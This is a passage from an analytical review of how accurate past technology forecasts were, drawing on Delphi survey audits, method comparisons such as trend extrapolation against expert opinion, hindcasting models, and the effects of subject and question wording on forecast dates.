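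The share of topics realised falls steadily as the forecast dates get later, but later topics had also had less time to come true, so the decline alone doesn't show that experts are worse at judging the distant future. Comparing the two surveys within a row avoids this problem, because their topics were due in the same years and the panels graded them at the same time. Among topics due in 1991–1995, 54% of those in the second survey were at least partly realised, compared with 35% in the first, whose experts were forecasting about six years further ahead.

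Extra time after the forecast date seems to have made less difference. The first survey's topics for 1986–1990 and the second survey's for 1991–1995 had similar horizons, but the first group had about five more years to come true. Its success rate was only five points higher, at 59% against 54%. The neighbouring pairs also differ by five points. The comparison is loose because the lists differed and the second survey's organisers could drop ideas that had already begun to look hopeless.

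The share of experts who answered "never", which a median date does not show, also helped predict which topics would go unrealised. For 72 of the first survey's topics, at least 30% of respondents said the topic would not be realised. Of those topics, 81% were still unrealised in 1996, compared with 42% of all topics. In the second survey the figures were 90% and 47%.

Distant milestones may slip by more years than near ones, which would explain the pattern in the table and make forecast gaps too short. But the pattern could also appear if long-range lists contain more technologies that never arrive. Auditors would need the years that the Japanese panels left out to distinguish between these explanations.

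## Which forecasting methods were most accurate

The Japanese reviews cover only Delphi surveys, so they cannot show whether another method would have done better. A team of American consultants compared methods in three audits, and each time forecasts that extended a measured trend were more accurate than forecasts based on expert opinion. However, the trend forecasters and the experts were answering different questions, so trend extrapolation may not be the better method.

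### Trends against experts

The consultants worked at the Tauri Group, later renamed Bryce, and carried out their first two audits for the US Defense Department. Fye and colleagues published the first, which covered about 300 technology forecasts. They recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including method, time horizon and type of source document. Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

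Mullins enlarged the sample in a 2012 report. According to a summary by New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, the team reviewed 300 documents, extracted 2,279 forecasts and verified 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, and six of the eight methods did significantly better than a random guess.

The table shows how five methods did in the third audit, which Mullins published in 2018. It leaves out methods with ten or fewer scored forecasts. Successes are events that fell within the 30% window. The last two columns cover events that had happened and that the auditors could date.

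| Method | Successes | Event dated | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 78 (49%) | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 36 (42%) | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 41 of 107 (38%) | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 128 (31%) | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 58 (17%) | 33% | 10.1 years |

If quantitative trend analysis and expert opinion were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 samples. Quantitative trend analysis also did significantly better than games and scenarios, but its lead over models could well be due to chance. Qualitative trend analysis did significantly better than expert opinion too.

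These tests make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat every forecast as independent. Forecasts from the same document share authors, a date and many assumptions, so they tend to fail together. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study. The quantitative trend forecasts come from only three documents: a NASA study of space (68% successful), a United Nations projection of urban and rural populations (43%), and a United Nations study of agriculture (20%). Without the NASA study, the success rate for quantitative trend analysis falls from 49% to 38%, the same as for models.

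Mullins also compared the average misses and concluded that quantitative trend analysis was more accurate than every other method in the table except models, which were slightly better. Only the comparison with experts holds up. Mullins greatly understated the uncertainty by subtracting the ends of one method's margin of error from the matching ends of the other's. This made models more accurate than trends by 0.3 to 0.5 years, but combining the two margins in the usual way gives a range from two years better to one year worse. With the margins combined correctly, the experts' average miss was still one to eight years larger than that of the trend forecasts.

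Putting Mullins's twelve outliers back into the sample also lowers the experts' success rate to 15%, significantly below the 21% that Mullins calculated for a random guesser.

The three audits had similar results, but they are not independent, because the same team did all of them with much the same rules and the 2012 report built on the data from the first. Together, they still make it unlikely that the advantage of trends over expert opinion is due to chance in sampling.

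### Whether and when

Fye and colleagues found that experts had the most forecasts whose events eventually happened, while quantitative methods predicted dates most accurately.

A forecaster can be good at predicting which technologies will arrive but bad at predicting when. Suppose experts in 2000 list ten new surgical tools that they expect in 2010. Nine arrive, but all of them in 2016. An analyst forecasts that ten existing tools will fall to particular prices in 2010, and seven do so between 2008 and 2012. The experts' realisation rate is 90% and the analyst's is 70%. If a forecast counts as a success only when it comes true within three years of the predicted date, the experts' success rate is zero and the analyst's is still 70%.

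This pattern makes sense. Engineers know which ideas are feasible and who is working on them, but the date a technology arrives may depend on funding, regulation or a supplier they don't know about. An analyst with a price series has measured how fast prices have changed in the past.

Mullins's 2018 figures do not show the same pattern, however. The auditors could date the event for only a third of the expert forecasts, the lowest share in the table, compared with two-thirds of the quantitative trend forecasts. Gordon and Helmer's experts seem to have been poor at predicting both whether developments would happen and when, but they were only one group, asked about unusually distant and ambitious developments. About 70% of the Japanese panels' topics were at least partly realised, which fits Fye's account better, but that figure includes many generous partial grades. The evidence that experts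 are poor at predicting dates is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are good at predicting whether things happen, and estimating the time between two milestones depends on dates.

### Do forecasts get worse with distance?

The audits' findings appear to conflict on whether forecasts become less accurate at longer horizons. Fye and colleagues found that they do, and the team's early work showed that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead did worse than shorter ones. In 2018 Mullins found no decline. In that audit, 16 of 47 ten-year forecasts succeeded (34%), compared with 42 of 124 for horizons of 11 to 20 years (34%) and 94 of 252 for longer ones (37%).

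These results are compatible, because the 2018 audit has no forecasts for less than ten years ahead. Accuracy could fall during the first decade and then level off.

The audits also differ in subject. The earlier ones covered only technology, but of the 435 forecasts that Mullins verified in 2018, 128 were about technology and 135 were about population. Population forecasts may lose accuracy slowly as the horizon lengthens, because most of the people who will be adults in twenty years are already alive. One of the largest sets of long-range forecasts in Mullins's audit was the United Nations' projection from 1969 to 2000.

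About a quarter of the expert forecasts looked more than 35 years ahead, and all of those long-range forecasts failed. But they account for only a small part of the experts' low success rate. Without them, the rate would rise from 17% to about 23%, still less than half the rate for quantitative trend analysis.

Mullins's success window widens with the forecast horizon, which also makes long-range forecasts look better than they are. The random guesser's success rate rises from 12% at ten years to 27% at 25, so the real forecasters' lead shrinks from 22 percentage points for ten-year forecasts to about 10 for those of more than twenty years. At 36 years the guesser reaches 38% and the lead disappears. The guesser is a crude benchmark, but it shows that forecasters' advantage over chance can shrink even when their success rate stays flat.

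However, the different samples are a more likely explanation than the widening window for the decline that the earlier audits found. Mullins took the statistical tests from those audits, so a widening window should have made their long-range forecasts look more accurate too.

Mullins also compared the errors in years with the horizon and saw no trend. That result does not depend on the window, but it covers only events that had happened, and Mullins had already removed the largest errors. The remaining errors also include zeros for many forecasts that made no claim about timing, as Muehlhauser points out in Open Philanthropy's notes on the audit. One example is a forecast that Africa's population would grow by 2.7% a year from 1965 to 2000.

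Tetlock's political forecasting study offers a cleaner comparison over shorter periods. Experts' forecasts predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes for questions one or two years ahead and about 13% for longer-range questions, most of which looked three to five years ahead. Muehlhauser had expected a larger decline. Although the study covered politics rather than technology, it gives reason not to assume that accuracy collapses after a few years.

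### Were the trend questions easier?

Forecasters in all three audits chose methods to suit their questions, or questions to suit their methods, so methods were not assigned at random. Extrapolating a trend requires a quantity that people have measured for years, such as a population or the performance of an antenna. Organisers are more likely to turn to experts when there is nothing to measure. Gordon and Helmer's panels had to predict when doctors would have "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases, and whether automation would have produced "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Nobody in 1964 had a data series to extend for either question.

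A trend forecaster can also skip a question when the data look too erratic, while an expert who receives a questionnaire with several hundred topics usually has less choice. So trend forecasters would probably have the better record even if the two methods were equally good.

In Mullins's data, forecasts about the economy did worst, with a success rate of 19%. About half of them came from games and scenarios, and only a tenth came from quantitative trend analysis. If economic forecasts did equally badly whatever the method, removing them would raise the success rate of games and scenarios from 31% to 39% and that of quantitative trend analysis from 49% to 53%, narrowing the gap from 18 points to 14. Subject therefore explains some of the difference, but this rough calculation does not correct for differences in difficulty between questions about the same subject, which can also be large.

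Mullins scored every forecast as a claim about timing, which may have made quantitative forecasts look less accurate. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women registered as employed in 1990 at 55.2%. The actual figure was 58.5%, but the auditors marked the forecast as a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. Forecasts about whether a new machine would exist could not fail in this way. Better scoring could therefore make the advantage of quantitative forecasts larger or smaller.

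Mullins tried to separate the effects of method, subject, horizon and geographic origin with a regression, which estimates the effects of several factors at once. No combination met Mullins's standard, and the audit concludes that nobody could build a model that predicts accuracy from these attributes. But the standard was extremely demanding, because a model had to explain about 80% of the variation in the errors. Factors that explained 20% or 30% would have failed this test, yet they would be useful to anyone choosing a forecasting method.

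### Improving on expert opinion

Some ways of gathering expert opinion seem to work better than others. Mullins's review of earlier research cites the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who found that forecasts experts agree on as a group are markedly less accurate than averages of experts' separate estimates. That favours Delphi surveys over committees, at least when the experts do not simply drift towards the published median.

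The same review cites a 1983 study by Carbone and colleagues in which experts revised quantitative forecasts and made them less accurate. But according to a 2024 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, quoted in New Space Economy, methods that combine quantitative analysis with human judgement are generally more successful. Both findings could be true if experts help by choosing which trend to extend and identifying what might interrupt it, but reduce accuracy when they adjust the result because it looks wrong to them.

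In a smaller study of a single panel, *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight* (2019), Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues checked a foresight exercise on medical devices five years later. Some technologies that the experts expected had not appeared, and others had appeared that they did not expect. The researchers suggest that experts think too much about particular devices and too little about the function a device performs. For example, experts who think about improving the needle may miss a skin patch that delivers the same drug. The experts who expected ISDN and did not foresee the internet made a similar mistake. Apreda and colleagues propose ways to make experts reason about functions, but their comparison does not test whether these would improve forecasts.

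*A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019) revisited a 1987 survey in which fifty licensed professionals judged whether and when 31 developments would occur in their field, which helps patients recover skills such as memory and attention. Thirty-one forecasts allow only a rough estimate of accuracy. If half came true, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points in either direction. Studies of a single panel also have no other method to compare with, so they can show how experts go wrong but not whether a trend analyst would have done better.

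### Testing trends on the past

Researchers can test trend extrapolation without waiting for the dates in past forecasts to arrive. In a hindcast, they take a historical series, hide everything after a certain year, and forecast the hidden part from the rest. Then they move the cut-off forward a year and repeat. A forty-year record of prices can produce hundreds of forecasts, but these overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Researchers test every method on the same questions, and no judge has to interpret vague wording.

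Lafond, in *Forecasting Technological Progress*, brings together a decade of work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking on forecasting how the cost and performance of technologies change. One of the models, which Lafond developed with J. Doyne Farmer, is a random walk with drift. In its simplest form, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

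log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + shock.

Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage makes a component 10% more expensive this year, its forecasts for future years also rise by 10%. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest cost and continues the average rate of change. A forecaster who fitted a straight line to all the past data would instead expect the cost to return to that line.

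The model also implies how wrong its forecasts should be. If the forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes, and σ is the typical size of a shock, then the typical error *t* years ahead is

σ × √(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the forecaster's estimate of the drift. That error repeats every year, so the second term eventually becomes the larger one.

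Suppose a sensor's cost has fallen by about 10% a year, with shocks of about 10%, and the forecaster has ten years of data. The typical error in the logarithm of the cost is 0.45 after ten years and 0.77 after twenty, so the actual cost will typically differ from the forecast by a factor of 1.6 after ten years and 2.2 after twenty. Because the logarithm falls by about 0.1 a year, the predicted date for reaching a given cost will typically be wrong by about four and a half years on a ten-year forecast and nearly eight years on a twenty-year one.

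In a hindcast, researchers can check whether real errors are as large as the formula predicts. If they are much larger, the forecaster's ranges are too narrow.

Even if the sensor's cost in this example behaved exactly as the model assumes, the forecast would fall within Mullins's success window only about half the time at ten years and slightly more often at twenty. So the 49% that quantitative trend analysis scored in the audit is not necessarily poor. A success rate that stays flat as the horizon lengthens also doesn't mean that the forecasts are equally precise, since the typical error in this example grows by more than three years.

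Forecasters also have to decide what drives the trend. They can assume that cost falls by a constant percentage every year, or that it does so each time the total number of units produced doubles. *Forecasting Technological Innovation* (2012) used hindcasts to compare such approaches and found that forecasts based on production were more accurate than those based on time. The result held for randomly chosen subsets of the technologies. But a forecaster who wants a date from the production rule must also predict how fast production will grow, and an error there can cancel the advantage. If production grows at a steady rate, the two rules give the same forecast.

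### When growth slows down

A constant rate of growth cannot describe how a technology spreads, because adoption eventually runs out of new users. Forecasters often fit an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls steadily as adoption approaches the ceiling:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − current level / ceiling).

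The ceiling is hard to estimate early because growth has barely slowed. Suppose a technology's initial growth rate is 30% a year and it has reached a tenth of its ceiling. The formula gives a growth rate of 27%. If growth falls to 24% in a bad year and the forecaster takes that for the underlying rate, the formula implies that the technology has already reached a fifth of its ceiling, so the forecast ceiling is half the true one. Growth of 30% in a good year would imply no ceiling.

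Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard methods of fitting S-curves tend to put the ceiling too low, and that this bias can persist even when the forecaster has observed 30% of the curve. Someone who relies on a fitted S-curve may therefore expect a technology to level off when most of its growth is still to come. This affects forecasts of the later stages most, because the fitted curve never reaches a milestone above its estimated ceiling.

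To correct the bias, Wagenvoort simulated many artificial S-curves with growth and noise like those in the real data, measured how far the usual method underestimated their ceilings, and adjusted the real estimate accordingly. The corrected estimates for electric vehicles and solar power implied continued strong growth.

In a second study in the same thesis, Wagenvoort and colleagues collected 120 historical growth records covering centuries of technology adoption. They found that growth is usually asymmetric, unlike the logistic curve, whose slowdown mirrors its speedup. An asymmetric curve with the same shape for every technology explained nearly 95% of the variation and gave better forecasts of data the researchers had held back. This suggests that the history of other technologies can supply information missing from the early data on a new one.

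The forecasts are still very uncertain. For solar power in 2050, the median is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range from 13 to 470. Wagenvoort reports that such ranges matched outcomes well in historical tests. This is hard to show for Delphi surveys that report only a median and quartiles.

Hindcasts can rank different ways of extending a trend, but they are much less useful for comparing trend extrapolation with expert judgment, because researchers can fit a formula using only data up to 1995, while experts already know what happened afterward. Hindcasts also need long records, which are more common for technologies that succeeded than for those that companies abandoned early.

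Extrapolation still requires judgement. A forecaster may be able to use past prices to predict when a sensor will cost ten dollars. But to predict when most new cars will have one, the forecaster must also judge whether carmakers will start fitting it at ten dollars, at five, or only when a regulator makes them.

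## Which subjects and kinds of question were forecast well

Trend forecasters may have done better partly because they had easier questions, so it matters which questions are easy. Two audits compared subjects within a single body of forecasts, and in both, forecasts about information technology came true most often. The audits are weaker evidence about how accurate the predicted dates were, because they checked only whether events had happened by a common deadline.

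### A hundred innovations from 1967

The 45% score for *The Year 2000* comes from Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). Kahn and Wiener had listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each one from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 meant the prediction had come true, with 1 for remarkable predictions and 2 for good ones. A 3 meant it might still come true, a 4 meant it was wrong, and a 5 meant the expert could not imagine what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

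Albright then sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were accurate. In each of the other fields, which included transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace, about half or fewer were accurate.

In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), three of the four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for months, human hibernation for hours or days, cheap ground-based missile defence, and nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining.

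Muehlhauser thinks Albright's method was reasonable, although it lacked a baseline. The experts on Albright's panel disagreed most about ambiguous forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping fit. A forecast could fail because of one dissenting expert. If seven experts gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125, which was too high to pass. It would have passed if one of the seven had been impressed enough to give it a 1. Computing was probably the most impressive field on the list by 2000, so it may have received more 1s, adding to its lead.

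The 100 forecasts covered nine fields, an average of eleven each, so changing one verdict could shift a typical field's score by nine percentage points. Even so, computing stands out as the only field whose forecasts came true nearly as often as Kahn and Wiener's stated confidence implied. They described a shorter, separate list of "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser takes this to mean chances of between 17% and 83%, so they must have given each item on the main list a better chance than 83%.

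Hines later graded the same 100 forecasts and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close. Counting the near misses gives 74%, close to the Japanese panels' 70%, which includes partly realised topics.

### Eighty-one military forecasts for 2020

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. Their five sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on defence technology, the findings of a US Army project, and a novel by an army intelligence officer. They left out vague statements and dropped the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available by 2020".

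Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Each forecast received between four and ten scores. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the subject best. The average score across all 81 forecasts was 0.76.

| Category | Forecasts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 14 | 0.95 |
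| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 19 | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 9 | 0.50 |

Kott and Perconti grouped the top three categories as information technologies, which averaged 0.87, and the other four as physical technologies, which averaged 0.65. If the two groups were equally predictable, a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in 200 when half-true forecasts count as successes, and about one time in 30 when they count as failures. These odds somewhat overstate the evidence for a real difference, because Kott and Perconti seem to have chosen the grouping after seeing the category averages. But the grouping matches the division Albright had already found in a different set of forecasts.

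The boundary between the groups is blurred, since most of the forecasts about hitting targets out of sight concern guidance, sensors or networks. Moving that category to the information group would hardly change the gap. The physical group also contains two pairs of contradictory forecasts, so at least one forecast in each pair had to fail. For example, one source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform. Without these four forecasts, the physical average would be between 0.67 and 0.72, still well below 0.87.

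The overall score of 0.76 depends heavily on a lenient test. A forecast counted as entirely true if someone in any technologically developed country had built a complete system and either qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this test to judge the technology separately from the politics, because armies often wait for a war before they buy new weapons. No army needed to have adopted an unmanned tank, gun or mortar, so six of the eight scientists who assessed that forecast gave it full marks. If the test had been ordinary military use, the average would probably have been much lower. The same test was strict for a handful of forecasts that something would *not* be available, because a single working system could prove them wrong.

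Kott and Perconti's test also did not penalize forecasts when the technology arrived early. Fye and colleagues, who used the same 30% window as Mullins, found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead succeeded. A weapon forecast in 1996 for 2020 but ready in 2003 would fall outside that window but pass Kott and Perconti's test. The gap between 14% and 76% is therefore weak evidence that military forecasters were better.

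Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of forecasts pointed to areas where research had advanced and was continuing. That figure is better evidence of whether a topic was worth funding than of when anything would arrive. They made this judgement themselves while holding senior posts at the Army's main research laboratory, so they were partly grading their own field's choices. Like the Japanese reviews, their audit and Albright's left out technologies that nobody had forecast.

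### Why information technology did better

Albright thinks computing and communication were forecast well because by 1967 the equipment had been growing steadily more capable and cheaper, and forecasters could see the trend. In a 2002 summary for Bell Labs, Albright suggests that Moore's Law, the regular improvement of computer chips, may have made the field more predictable than others.

The speed of a trend may matter as much as its steadiness. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) calculated how much energy weapons could direct at a target, relative to their weight and the time they took. The measure rose fairly regularly from the bows of 1300 to the tanks of 2015, but since the 1830s it has taken about 15 years to double. Chip performance doubles about every two years. Suppose a forecaster underestimates the performance an application will need by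 a factor of eight, or three doublings. The application will arrive about six years late if it depends on chips, and about 45 years late if it depends on Kott's measure.

Over the 33 years that Kahn and Wiener were looking ahead, a quantity that doubles every two years grows more than 90,000-fold, while one that doubles every 15 years grows less than fivefold. They could badly misjudge what a computing application needed, and it could still arrive by 2000. This would explain Albright's result well, but neither audit tested it by recording which forecasts rested on a measured trend. It also doesn't fully explain Kott and Perconti's results. Their cyber and electronic warfare category scored 0.94, even though half of its forecasts were about weapons such as microwave beams and electromagnetic pulses, which don't obviously benefit from better chips.

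Information technology may also face fewer obstacles outside the laboratory, such as regulation and weak demand. Engineers could already build nuclear explosives in 1967, so companies must avoid mining with them largely because of safety, law, cost and politics. But such obstacles can't fully explain the gap in scores, at least for weapons. Kott and Perconti's readiness test removes many of them, because a weapon can pass without a buyer, and physical technologies still scored 22 points lower. The obstacles may still have had some effect, since an army that doesn't expect to buy a weapon has little reason to pay for a prototype.

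Vague wording probably helped the information forecasts. Two of them were that multispectral sensors, which record several bands of light, would be available and that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. One forecast from the physical group could fail in many more ways, because it required an airframe to lift a light combat vehicle with its crew inside and carry it more than 1,500 kilometres at up to 200 kilometres an hour.

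Some of the information forecasts were also easy. One was that satellites and aircraft such as JSTARS, an American radar plane, would track enemy forces, which JSTARS had already done in the 1991 Gulf War. But easy forecasts probably don't explain the whole difference. To bring the information average down to 0.65, we would have to discard about 24 of the 38 forecasts as certain to come true, without discarding any of the physical ones. A better test would be to have people who don't know the outcomes rate every forecast for difficulty and precision, and then compare subjects among forecasts with similar ratings.

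Forecasts on other subjects have sometimes done well too. Kott and Perconti cite a 2011 study by Parente and Anderson-Parente of 18 scenarios for mental health care. In 1981, forecasters had expected nine to happen within thirty years and nine not to, and they were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 20. In Japan's first survey, forecasts about health also did better than those about information technology when partly realised topics were counted.

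### From a prototype to an effect on society

Forecasts about one technology can refer to events as different as a component reaching a level of performance, a team showing a working prototype, a company starting to sell a product, most people adopting the technology, or the technology changing how society works. Kott and Perconti found that even the word "technology" could mean a component, a complete system, or what the system lets its user do.

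Later stages are harder to date because more things have to go right. In an invented example, a forecaster expects a prototype of a walking aid in ten years, a product five years after that, and wide adoption another ten years later. The forecaster is typically wrong by five years about the prototype, four about the time to a product, and six about the time from product to adoption. If these errors are independent, the typical error for the adoption date is

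√(5² + 4² + 6²) = 8.8 years.

If one cause, such as a lack of money, delays every stage, the errors simply add up to 15 years.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened, and it provides the clearest evidence that effects are harder to forecast. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true, and those about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Expertise in the specific subject made no difference, which fits the idea that technical knowledge is not enough to foresee how people will respond.

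Gordon and Helmer saw the same problem in their panels' answers. Their population experts agreed much more about when birth control would be available than about how far people would accept it. Other panels expected factories to produce synthetic protein commercially within about forty years, but thought a fair worldwide food distribution system might not exist until well into the twenty-first century. The automation panel expected international agreements to guarantee everyone in the world a minimum income or its equivalent by 2024, with quartiles of 2018 and 2100. Bauman notes in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), an informal review for RAND, that a few countries had experimented with basic incomes by 2020, but there was no worldwide scheme.

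The date a weapon is ready can depend heavily on political decisions as well as engineering. Gordon and Helmer asked their weapons panel when each system would be ready under existing policy and under a crash programme. For more than half of the systems, the panel thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait. The experts then had to give a single date that allowed for the chance of such a programme, and their answers were typically spread about 40% more widely than their dates for existing policy. These figures record what the experts believed, so they don't show that the single-date forecasts were less accurate.

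Adoption isn't always hard to forecast, however. One of the best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list was an adoption forecast, that business use of computers would become pervasive. Kott and Perconti also describe TechCast, a project that forecasts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Its organiser, William Halal, reported that forecasts for ten years ahead were typically off by one to three years. That is impressive if the checks were sound, but they apparently relied on experts' opinions of whether a technology had reached 30%.

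When a gap is calculated from old forecasts, both dates should refer to the same stage. If the first date is for a prototype and the second is for wide use of a more advanced system, the gap includes the time people take to adopt the technology as well as the time engineers take to improve it. For AI, this could make a takeoff in capabilities look years longer than the forecasters meant.

### How wording moves a date

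Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study shows how far a forecast date can move when organisers change the question. Its science panel considered personality-control drugs in three successive rounds.

| Round | What the panel had to date | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Personality-control drugs | 2050 | 1984–2050 |
| Third | Widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs that produce specific psychological reactions | 2000 | 1980–2033 |
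| Fourth | Widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, other than alcohol, to change specific personality characteristics | 1983 | 1980–2000 |

The median date moved 67 years earlier in two rounds, even though the later questions required wide use and social acceptance. Perhaps the short label made some experts think of mind control, while the longer descriptions reminded them of drugs that already existed. Doctors were prescribing tranquillisers to millions of people by 1964, so if those count, the final forecast had come true before the panel made it.

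The new wording may not have caused the whole change. Some experts left the panel and others joined, and Gordon and Helmer warn that the group was too small to say why the median moved. Before the fourth round, they told the experts that most of the panel expected the drugs by 2000, and passed on the minority's reasons for expecting a longer wait. The question method also changed. In the second round the experts gave probabilities for a series of periods, and the organisers worked out when each expert's total reached 50%. In later rounds the experts named that year themselves. The original median and upper quartile were both 2050, so that year may have stood for "a long time from now".

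The science panel and the automation panel both answered an identically worded question about when people would extend their intelligence by linking their brains directly to a computer. The science panel's median was 2020, with quartiles of 1990 and "never". The automation panel's was 2010, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600. A ten-year difference between two small panels is therefore unremarkable, and the drug forecast's move from 2000 to 1983 is not much larger. The earlier move from 2050 to 2000 is harder to explain by a change of panel members.

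Rewording doesn't always move the median much. The same science panel first dated chemical control over heredity to 1993. When the organisers narrowed this to correcting hereditary defects, the median became 2000, and it stayed there when they specified that the method only had to be feasible, whether or not people accepted it. Clearer wording can also bring experts' estimates closer together. The automation panel gave a median of 1995 and an upper quartile of 2025 for a machine that would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. Gordon and Helmer then explained that "understand" meant only being able to answer printed questions in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the upper quartile to 2000, both of which turned out to be decades too early.

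Rewording a question can change the forecast gap between two milestones. If organisers reword the first milestone and its median forecast moves 17 years earlier, the gap grows by 17 years, even though nobody has changed their mind about how fast the technology will develop. Wording has also affected forecasts in surveys of AI researchers.

Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for a gradual development. For example, two experts might both expect household robots to spread from 1% of homes in 1990 to half in 2015. If they are asked only when robots will be in use, one may answer 1990 and the other 2015, so their answers will differ by 25 years even though they expect the same future.

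## Whether forecast dates were too early or too late

The evidence on whether experts usually expect technologies too soon looks contradictory. If they do, anyone using an old survey could correct for it by adding a few years to every date. Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts overestimated the time to an event as often as they underestimated it, and Mullins reached the same conclusion about forecasts made at least ten years ahead. But researchers who examined surveys in Germany, Austria and Britain called the experts too optimistic, and for decades Japanese experts have said that some technologies are about fifteen years away.

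### Average errors in the American audits

The table shows Mullins's signed timing errors, in years, for the five methods with the most forecasts. A minus sign means that events came earlier than forecast.

| Method | Events dated | Mean error | Median error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 52 | +0.6 | +1.8 | −14 to +16 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 25 | −0.4 | 0 | −21 to +22.5 |
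| Models | 63 | −1.4 | 0 | −20 to +14 |
| Games and scenarios | 64 | −0.8 | 0 | −22 to +19 |
| Expert opinion | 19 | −6.3 | −6 | −23 to +10 |

Across all 236 dated events, including 13 from two smaller groups, the mean error is −1.0 years. The margin of error is about 1.1 years either way, so the true average could be zero. Restoring the twelve outliers that Mullins removed would change the mean to −1.8 years, but the auditors had probably misread some of those forecasts. The ranges show that a near-zero average is a poor guide to the error in any single date. Adding two years to every forecast would have made the dates more accurate for events that happened later than forecast and less accurate for those that happened earlier.

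Mullins's general conclusion does not fit the expert forecasts. The margin of error on their average is about five years, so chance probably doesn't explain why the events came so early. But the audit left out events that had not happened, and it could record early arrivals more easily than late ones. An event that the 1964 panels forecast for 2000 could have come up to 36 years early, while an auditor working in 2018 could not have recorded a delay of more than 18 years.

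### Studies that call experts optimistic

Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used Delphi surveys from Germany (1993) and Austria (1998) to examine whether organisers should rely on top specialists or on a wider group. Participants who rated their own knowledge more highly gave more optimistic answers. Among those with the highest self-ratings, people working in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. They were especially hopeful that innovations would be realised and would be novel, and that their own side could lead in exploiting them commercially.

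Tichy attributes the bias to the specialists' personal involvement and their tendency to underestimate the problems of putting a technology into practice and spreading it. The bias was stronger for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering innovations. This may be because the main obstacles to such innovations lie outside the laboratory, where a specialist's knowledge helps less.

However, Tichy compared groups of experts with each other, not with what happened. The Austrian survey had a standard horizon of 15 years, according to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003), so most of its forecasts were still open in 2002. Suppose top specialists expect a portable dialysis machine in 2008 and everyone else expects it in 2012. If the machine arrives in 2006, both groups were too pessimistic, but the more optimistic specialists were closer. Tichy's result shows that the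 choice of panel can affect a forecast, but not which group's dates were better. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of methods for forecasting health technologies, cites research suggesting that greater expertise can improve accuracy.

Better evidence of optimism comes from checking old forecasts against what happened. Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, assessed experts' estimates from Britain's national exercise and found them too optimistic. The programme began in 1994, so Brandes could follow its forecasts for fifteen years at most. That is long enough to show that a technology expected in 2000 was late, but often too short to show how late it would be.

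Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their own predictions. They considered the forecasts over-optimistic. Many had also become thoroughly disillusioned with the project, which may have made them harsher judges than the Japanese panels, who freely gave partial grades. No more than eight years had passed, so they had little basis for judging the more distant dates.

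*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* checked 40 breakthroughs predicted by the magazine *MIT Technology Review*. Only four had passed $10 billion in sales after roughly 10 to 15 years. The study suggests that the forecasters had too little accountability, but also considers whether the technologies needed more time. Sales measure the size of a market, so a technology could have arrived when the magazine's editors expected and still have missed the threshold.

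### Topics whose dates kept moving

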